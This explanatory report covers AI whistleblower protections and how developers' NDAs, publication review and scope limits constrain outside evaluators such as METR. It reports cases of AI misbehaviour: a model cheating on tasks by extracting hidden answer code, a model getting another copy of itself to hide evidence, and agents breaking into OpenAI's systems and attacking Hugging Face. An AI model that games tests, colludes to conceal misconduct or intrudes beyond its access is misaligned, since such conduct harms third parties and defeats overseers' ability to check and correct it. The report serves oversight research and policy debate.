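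Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

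If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill has support in both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that back it. But Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 while a Republican remains president, and Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain.

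Congress could also reduce the protection that staff already have. The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If that section became law unchanged, staff in California might no longer be able to report a company for breaking its own framework, even if SB 53's protections for staff survived. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since published an explanation of the bill in which more protective state laws would stand. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

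### Britain and the European Union

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. As IBTimes UK explains, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show one of the kinds of failure the Act lists. Danger to health or safety is on the list, even if nobody has broken a law, and a researcher in London would not have to predict 50 casualties for a danger to count. Damage to computer networks would count on this ground only if someone's health or safety depended on them.

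The law protects disclosures of information but not bare opinions. If Andreas Kirsch's summary of the DeepMind clause is right, section 43J would stop Google from using the clause against a researcher who revealed a dangerous test result in the way the law requires, but might not stop Google from using it against someone who only called the company reckless.

The conditions for protection become stricter the further the information travels from the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs little beyond the reasonable belief. A worker who tells a regulator on an official list must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's field. Britain has no general AI regulator, so workers may find it hard to identify which regulator to tell.

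A worker who goes to the press normally has to meet further conditions. She must not be acting for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and she must have a recognised reason for going outside, such as having already told her employer substantially the same thing. A checker who was overruled has this reason. A tribunal would then consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing and how the employer responded to the first report.

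The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, former employees, self-employed contractors, and people working under the direction of contractors and suppliers. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so details vary.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law, but these include conduct that complies with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms those models could cause. A reckless release could therefore be a breach even though the Act doesn't set a precise danger threshold.

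Staff can report directly to an authority without telling their employer. They can publish if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can publish at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. People who follow these rules are not liable for breaking a confidentiality duty if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

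### Ana's legal position

Suppose Ana works in San Francisco and the chief executive has just overruled her. Under SB 53, her confidentiality agreement can't stop her from giving her test result, nine break-ins in twenty attempts, to the state attorney general if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken its published framework. She doesn't have to prove that it has, but she needs an answer to the executives' claim that the test network was weaker than a real one, such as a comparison of the test network's defences with those of a typical bank.

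The executives in this case may have broken no law, which is more likely if the framework is vague. Ana would then have to show a catastrophic risk by connecting a break-in at a test network to an attack that could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, perhaps by showing that hospitals use the same defences. If the likely harm were smaller, she would have no clear protection for reporting it to anyone.

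A California court may soon narrow this gap. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance that breaks a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he wins, employees elsewhere could more easily argue that they reasonably believed careless testing was illegal, and general whistleblower law would then protect their reports.

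None of the Californian laws would protect Ana if she gave the figure to a journalist. The constitutional right to free speech wouldn't protect her either, because it restrains the government and not private employers. In London she might be protected, because she had already told her employer. In Paris she would normally have to go to an authority first and wait before speaking to the journalist.

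### Ben's legal position

Ben, the evaluator whose team got eight successes in twenty attempts, has much less protection in the United States. SB 53 covers employees, and Ben doesn't work for the developer. His organisation signed the NDA, and American whistleblower laws mostly protect individuals from their employers and do not release one organisation from its contract with another.

SEC Rule 21F-17 is an exception because the person who wants to speak doesn't have to be an employee. National Law Review reports that the SEC has used it against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that impeded their clients from communicating with the SEC. A federal court in New York has also rejected an argument that the SEC went too far by applying the rule to any "person". A developer therefore couldn't use an NDA to stop Ben from telling the SEC that the developer had misled investors. The trade-secret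 immunity also covers any individual, though it may not cover Ben's organisation.

California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public. This would rarely help Ben, because few worrying test results count as critical safety incidents. Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve harm that has already happened. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The office must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. SB 53 also does not free members of the public from NDAs.

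The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers contractors, but it would only partly help Ben because it defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. If the developer paid Ben directly as a consultant, the bill would forbid the developer to punish him for warning Congress. But the evaluation organisation pays Ben's salary. The bill would forbid the organisation to dismiss him for the warning, which would help if the organisation wanted to please the developer. The bill would probably not stop the developer from suing the organisation or refusing to work with it again.

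British law has the same weakness. Section 43J applies to agreements between workers and their own employers, so it could void a gag clause in Ben's employment contract but not the NDA between two companies.

The EU's directive comes closest to protecting outside evaluators. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the person who reports, and it treats early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. Ben's organisation could use that rule if the developer ended an evaluation halfway through. Its case would be harder to make if the developer didn't invite it to test the next model. An evaluator based in Berkeley under a contract governed by Californian law would also struggle to get an American court to apply the directive.

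The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger. Unlike Ben, employees of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would be covered. But federal employees commit a crime if they disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation, so a CAISI tester would be much safer taking secret results to an inspector general or to Congress than to the press.

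### Paying for a dispute

Legal protection often means only that someone can sue after losing their job. To win, they have to show that the employer punished them for reporting, and employers usually give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A court might need months of evidence to decide which account is true.

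Some laws make retaliation easier to prove. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The federal bill would adopt a similar rule, and the EU's directive also puts the burden on the employer once the employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm.

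The cost can still be prohibitive. Suppose Ana's employer dismisses her after she reports her result, and her next job pays $150,000 a year less. A lawsuit takes two years, so she loses $300,000 in pay. Her lawyers cost $250,000, which she recovers only if she wins, and she has an even chance of winning. If a court can award her the lost pay and her legal costs, her expected result is

0.5 × $300,000 − 0.5 × $250,000 − $300,000 = −$275,000

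The federal bill would double the back pay, which would improve her expected result to

0.5 × $600,000 − 0.5 × $250,000 − $300,000 = −$125,000

Even with double back pay, she would need about a 65 per cent chance of winning to expect to break even. These invented figures leave out interest, other damages and the value of getting her job back, all of which would help her. They also leave out unvested equity, which could be worth more than her salary, and the chance that other AI companies would hesitate to hire her.

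Ana would also have to pay her lawyers as the case went on, unless they agreed to wait for a share of any money she won. A complaint to a government agency is cheaper, because investigators do some of the work. But under the federal bill, the Department of Labor would have 180 days to decide before Ana could go to court, and by then the model she had tried to stop would have been on the market for about six months.

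## Evaluators' nondisclosure agreements and the developer's right to review reports

American whistleblower law does little to protect Ben, the invented evaluator whose team saw a new model break into a test network in eight of twenty attempts. What he may disclose depends mostly on the NDA his organisation signed to get pre-release access. Developers and evaluators rarely publish these agreements. The best public account of one is the note on independence that METR attaches to its reports on OpenAI's models.

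In its early tests, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under NDA. METR later explained that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings outside the two companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions, and METR asked people not to say that it had audited the models. By August 2025, it was publishing detailed reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had to approve them first.

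### From the offer of access to a draft

The developer first offers access, and the evaluator signs an NDA to get it. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR access and information, almost none of which an ordinary customer gets. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model had misbehaved.

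If anyone can download a model, evaluators can test it without the developer's help and without signing an agreement with the developer. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 evaluations from March 2023 to November 2025. METR did ten in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three were all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so developers influence it mainly through the access and information they offer.

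The process can move quickly. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives the dates, all in November 2025:

- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model.
- 5 November: METR gained access to the model's visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions.
- 7 November: METR received another checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
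- 11 November: METR learned that the checkpoint of 7 November was the final one.
- 12 November: METR learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally run the tests again.
- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.
- 19 November: METR published the report.

METR had two days between the warning about the bug and sending its draft. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* allows one to two weeks for a standard round of tests that includes manual work, and several weeks for the most thorough. If OpenAI had disputed a finding in the draft, the two sides would have had to settle it within five days, or METR would have had to publish later. An evaluator that wants to publish its report when a model comes out has a reason to concede small points.

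METR sent the checklist because its conclusions depended on some facts it couldn't observe. OpenAI assured it, for example, that nothing in training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these answers were true without verifying them. It published a summary of OpenAI's answers on four of its five key assumptions. For the other, it wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

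That assumption concerned how quickly OpenAI's models might improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 2 hours 40 minutes and estimated that OpenAI's models would, in the worst case, reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR set a cautious threshold of 20 hours, below which it thought a model was unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own while evading shutdown.

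The worst case allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was using equally capable models internally 60 days before release. METR chose the 60-day figure itself. Readers can check METR's method, but they cannot check the confidential information from OpenAI that later made METR more confident in the 20-hour ceiling.

If the information had shown a gap of 180 days instead, the worst case would have risen to about 27 hours, well above the ceiling. Time horizons double about every four months on the faster of the two trends METR uses, so the extra 120 days would have added roughly one doubling. METR would have had to withdraw its reassurance because of a fact the public didn't know, and OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing the new conclusion.

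### The informal understanding and the legal right

METR sent its drafts to OpenAI's communications and legal staff and needed their approval. In nearly identical notes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR describes an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR says that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes that it considered problematic.

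But METR adds in both notes that OpenAI's legal power went beyond this understanding, because the company could have stopped METR from publishing any judgement about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluations as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

An informal understanding depends on the people who reached it. Suppose Ben's organisation has one with a developer, and the developer's new head of communications refuses to approve Ben's report because it will frighten customers. Ben can object that the review was not meant for this, but if the developer still refuses, his organisation has to withhold the report or break the NDA. It might not be free to explain publicly why it hasn't published the report.

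Reviewers who kept to the understanding and removed only confidential information could still remove Ben's main finding, that the model exceeds the developer's danger threshold. His evidence is the eight successful break-ins. If the developer considers an unreleased model's hacking ability confidential, its reviewers can strike out that figure, and then the conclusion too, because it reveals that the model can break into networks.

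GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a conclusion can depend on what the developer shares. METR tried to measure its time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
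|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours, with very wide uncertainty |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The trend was public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block the conclusion to the extent that it depended on scores that were still confidential.

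OpenAI has less control over what evaluators publish once a model is on the market. METR says it can freely publish the parts of an evaluation that depended only on information that has since become public. Ben could also repeat his test as an ordinary customer and publish the result. However, the released model may refuse to attack a network, and he may no longer be able to read its raw reasoning. His warning would also come too late to influence the decision to release the model.

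METR was at least free to disclose that it had signed an NDA and that OpenAI had approved its report, so readers can take the restriction into account. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, by contrast, required departing staff to keep the terms secret.

### What OpenAI's reviewers removed

METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025 with some passages blacked out. On LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed three kinds of material that METR had redacted:

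- further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought this kind of review was reasonable for a public report that was not meant as formal oversight.

The checklist is probably the most important of the three, because METR relied on OpenAI's answers in judging whether its measurements were misleading. A company that says it "did not train the model to hide its reasoning" may be claiming less than one that says "nothing in training could have taught the model to hide its reasoning". Readers who see only a summary can't make such comparisons. Other researchers might also have interpreted the missing reasoning extracts differently.

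OpenAI asked for a more revealing change to METR's review of its gpt-oss-120b model. Before releasing the model's weights for anyone to download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The aim was to test whether a malicious user could raise the model to the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations.

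METR originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's research paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because the company considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so and described the change in a footnote as its one material edit. It again reported that its conclusions had not changed.

OpenAI's reason is the ordinary one that people write more frankly in drafts they expect to stay private. If METR could quote earlier versions, OpenAI might have shared only the finished paper. But METR had used the comparison to discuss whether OpenAI had followed METR's advice to publish clear criteria for the High level. Without the comparison, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's account of its criteria became clearer or vaguer between the draft and the final paper.

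### What METR could say about rejected advice

OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR published its own count and marked six of its recommendations as highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | All adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
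| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

METR's figures total eight, one fewer than OpenAI's nine. The difference may be the recommendation about clear criteria, which METR considered only partly addressed.

Although METR was under an NDA, it could publicly describe this disagreement in some detail, including what it had asked for and how OpenAI responded. It wrote that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High, or its reasons for those criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. METR reported that OpenAI had not shared the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them in advance.

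Readers learn much less about the recommendations that METR considered less urgent. METR's table shows that OpenAI did not adopt four of the six additional tests, but METR didn't describe those four. OpenAI explained which recommendations it had applied, and why, in the document it published with the model. For most of the rejected advice, the public therefore has OpenAI's explanation but no reply from METR.

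OpenAI had also decided in advance which advice METR could give. Recommendations had to concern testing for dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI's guidelines at one point also allowed advice about safeguards, but a later version did not. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. If OpenAI had offered Ben a review on these terms, he could have said that a test was too easy, but recommending a three-month delay to the release would have been out of scope.

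Still, some of METR's advice clearly improved the testing. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, could help decide whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate how well models performed, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

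### How METR limits its own staff's speech

METR also has internal rules that go beyond protecting particular secrets. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which unreleased model they are testing and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among people who all know what it is.

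The policy allows staff to comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and they must make clear that they are doing so. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks a component that METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better at a set of tasks than another's. Outside METR's official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to being able to do a certain task.

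METR has good reason for this rule because a researcher can reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose a podcast host asks Ben whether any AI model can break into a well-defended network. An honest "yes" would disclose his result. If he usually answers "no" to such questions but declines this time, listeners will guess that he has seen something. To protect the secret, he has to decline every time, even when he knows nothing. METR also warns its staff that confirming they do *not* have access to something can give information away.

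The rule therefore covers more of Ben's ordinary speech than a typical NDA would. He might have believed for years, from public evidence alone, that models would soon be able to break into networks. After his test, he would struggle to show that his view still rested only on that evidence, so the safest course would be to stop talking about it. Journalists and legislators would then no longer hear the general opinion of someone who knows the subject well.

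METR's staff can still criticise a company over public facts, which a broad nondisparagement clause would forbid. Ben could point out that the developer's published framework doesn't explain how it measures the strength of a test network, but he couldn't explain why he was raising it that week.

METR trains new staff in the policy with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Even within the organisation, only the people working on an evaluation can see what the model produced. If Ben worked under similar rules and his manager decided not to press the developer over his result, he couldn't freely ask colleagues on other projects whether the manager was wrong.

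### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

An NDA can also hide the relationship between an evaluator and a developer. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid for. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December.

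For about six weeks, people who read about FrontierMath could not have known that OpenAI, whose models it would test, had commissioned it. Epoch then named OpenAI as a supporter but did not immediately explain that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. For 50 problems, OpenAI was to receive the statements but not the solutions, so that Epoch could test models independently.

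This information mattered because OpenAI had itself tested o3 on FrontierMath and reported a score of about 25 per cent. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test. According to a reply from Epoch to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. One of the mathematicians who had written problems wondered how anyone would check that OpenAI kept the promise, even if it were in writing.

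The mathematicians had also agreed to keep their problems secret, and many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch says its agreement with OpenAI allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. It told some of them this, without naming the company, but did not do so systematically. In its reply on the forum, Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

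Epoch was free to publish its evaluations of any model, including OpenAI's, and nothing suggests that OpenAI altered a result. But its agreement restricted it from disclosing a fact that readers needed to interpret the results. If Ben's employer had a similar agreement, he could publish a critical score but not mention that the developer had seen the test in advance. Epoch has since promised to proactively disclose industry funding and data access for future benchmarks.

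### Government evaluators

The British government has published more about its arrangements with developers than the American government has, but not the terms that matter most here. The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, said in its approach to evaluations that it aimed to publish a "select portion" of its results and would restrict proprietary and sensitive information, and anything related to national security. It also keeps the details of its methods secret so that developers can't prepare their models for its tests. The institute said it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release models.

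Ministers don't routinely confirm which models the institute has tested. When a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An outsider who sees no report on a model therefore doesn't know whether the institute never tested it, found nothing, or found something it can't publish.

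In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that anyone could read the government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology handles these agreements. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for three years. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) proposes a new programme for sharing technical information.

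Neither memorandum contains a term about publishing findings or letting the company review them. Both are voluntary and not legally binding, but they allow separate binding agreements. If the institute has promised to keep a developer's secrets or submit its reports for approval, the promise is probably in one of those agreements, which don't appear to be public.

The US government has published less. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the US testing body, now called CAISI. The first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were also memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships.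 The announcement gives no terms on confidentiality, review or publication, and the agreements don't appear to be public.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, and it can test in classified settings. Its results may be too sensitive to publish even when the developer has no objection.

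But government evaluators have an audience in government that Ben lacks. Staff from across the US government can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through a task force on national security. The work of Britain's AI Security Institute informs ministers and officials. If a developer overruled either body, people with the power to propose a law or open an inquiry might still hear about it. How much testers can tell them depends partly on unpublished agreements. The public may hear mainly from the developers. For example, the institute referred readers to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI for an account of how government testers had helped the companies find and fix weaknesses.

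### The case for review and its limit

Publication review gives evaluators access to information that a developer would not share with someone free to publish it. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist had made it more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could not have found these incidents by testing the released model, and was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's ability to detect such behaviour and willingness to disclose it.

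METR also argues that it can learn how to do these evaluations sooner if it doesn't first have to negotiate a formal oversight role. A developer that had to give outside evaluators an unlimited right to publish might not invite any, and the public would then have only the developer's own report.

OpenAI has allowed METR to publish some unflattering facts, including the model's record of cheating and the company's refusal to share its thresholds. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5, gpt-oss, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol as a result of OpenAI's review. This is evidence that OpenAI's reviewers did not demand a purely favourable account.

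However, METR's conclusions about the danger of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were all reassuring, and it did not judge whether gpt-oss was safe to release, so OpenAI had little reason to block publication. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was more damaging, but the public already knew about the attack. There is no publicly known case in which an evaluator under one of these agreements told OpenAI that an unreleased model was too dangerous, OpenAI disagreed, and the evaluator then asked for approval to publish.

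A simple calculation shows why the reassuring reports reveal so little about such a case. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a developer's reviewers remove only secrets or that they would also block an alarming conclusion that the company disputes. In both cases they would approve a reassuring report, so even a hundred such reports should leave the reader at 50 per cent. Now suppose the developer approves an alarming report that it disputes. If reviewers who remove only secrets would approve it nine times in ten, and those who also block disputed conclusions would do so once in ten, the chance that they remove only secrets becomes

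(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A reader would learn more from one disputed report than from any number of undisputed ones. But if the developer blocked that report, the reader might never know it existed, because the NDA could also prevent the evaluator from saying it had written one.

According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords claimed in 2026 that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch. The member said that some of these could have yielded instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. This may be a test of the British arrangements, but the claim doesn't establish that the institute advised against the release, since testers often find such weaknesses and a developer may fix them before launch.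 It also doesn't show that Anthropic disputed the finding or tried to stop the institute from publishing it.

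## Limits on what evaluators may examine and the loss of future access

Even without editing an evaluator's report, a developer can keep findings out of it by limiting what the evaluator may examine. The developer can also choose whom to invite next time, which gives evaluators a reason to hold back even when their contracts let them speak.

Suppose Ben's agreement covers one test on one network. When the executives answer that this network was weaker than a real one, Ben can't test the model on a stronger network because the agreement doesn't cover it. He can only write that he doesn't know whether they are right. If he had run the second test and the developer had redacted the result, he could at least have argued about it with the executives, and perhaps with the board. The narrow scope means he has no second result to raise with anyone or to disclose under a whistleblower law or carve-out.

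### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented example is the outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher on contract to METR carried it out at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

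The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, and work began that evening. They had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only being tested?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
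6. Did different copies of the models work together, and how?
7. Did the test that the agents were taking contribute to their behaviour?

One day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions that such an investigation should cover. The agreement's first six questions closely resemble items on that list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test, a benchmark that other people had designed, was partly at fault. The investigators found that it probably was, partly because many of its tasks were impossible. That finding was useful, but the agreement left out an item on METR's list, how the behaviour arose in training, from which readers would have learned more about OpenAI's own decisions.

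The scope also did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's next model is safe to test would probably start with those questions.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators could not check the claim about administrator access because it was out of scope, but their evidence was consistent with the claim about the last attack. OpenAI had said publicly that related behaviour began in training in May and that the agents' intrusion into its own systems continued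 after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either.

### Two return visits

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. On the second visit, they worked with the transcripts they already had, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. They received a much larger set only on the third visit.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What was still missing |
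|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Enough time with the archive of agents' messages, which arrived in full late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Slightly less than a tenth of the relevant activity |

The investigators found the gap in the second set themselves. Each message in the archive should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

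The missing transcripts could easily have changed the findings. Suppose that three transcripts contain evidence of some important behaviour. If the investigators receive a random 30 per cent of all transcripts, the chance that they see none of the three is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

If they receive 90 per cent, it falls to

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

OpenAI chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators were more likely to see the behaviour OpenAI already knew about and less likely to see anything it hadn't thought to look for. Wijk and colleagues report that they learned a lot on both return visits and substantially revised their report each time.

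On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data, but said they were happy to go ahead with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI took that offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the rest. After the check showed how much was missing, OpenAI collected a nearly complete set within days. Since the proposal was optional, it would be unfair to say that OpenAI gave way under pressure. The investigators could show that the data was incomplete only because they had the archive to compare it with. Ben, testing a model through an API, would have nothing similar and might mistake a selected set of records for the complete set.

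### The locked model and the redactions

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators could read these agents' transcripts but could not give the model new questions or tasks. They therefore could not run the most direct kind of experiment, which is to change one instruction and rerun the task to see if the model still misbehaves.

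OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting a model that has just broken into another company is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI may not have needed to rule out a few supervised experiments in an isolated system. The decision protected OpenAI's research secrets as well as everyone's security.

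The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, though they could ask for it and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies made up the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

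The agreement guaranteed that METR and Redwood could publish a high-level description of the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used.

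According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Such a statement is useful because an evaluator who can't reveal a fact can still change the wording to warn readers that something important is missing.

OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face report also covered more than secrets. The investigators say they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In its notes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR reported no changes in tone due to OpenAI's review. Some of the edits to the Hugging Face report were corrections, but outsiders can't tell how many of the others softened it.

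### The criticism and OpenAI's answers

On 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs and for details of earlier incidents. OpenAI's reply of 31 August referred him to the METR and Redwood report, among other documents. Casar (2026) answered that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He listed open questions, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet and how OpenAI had classified the models involved under its safety framework.

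His complaint identifies a danger in narrow investigations, which is that a careful report on some questions can lend credibility to a company that hasn't answered others. The investigators had clearly stated the limits of their work, but they couldn't control how OpenAI would use it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote in a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only a single week. He asked whether the company had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether they had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole period of the agents' activity. He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendation from its board's Safety and Security Committee.

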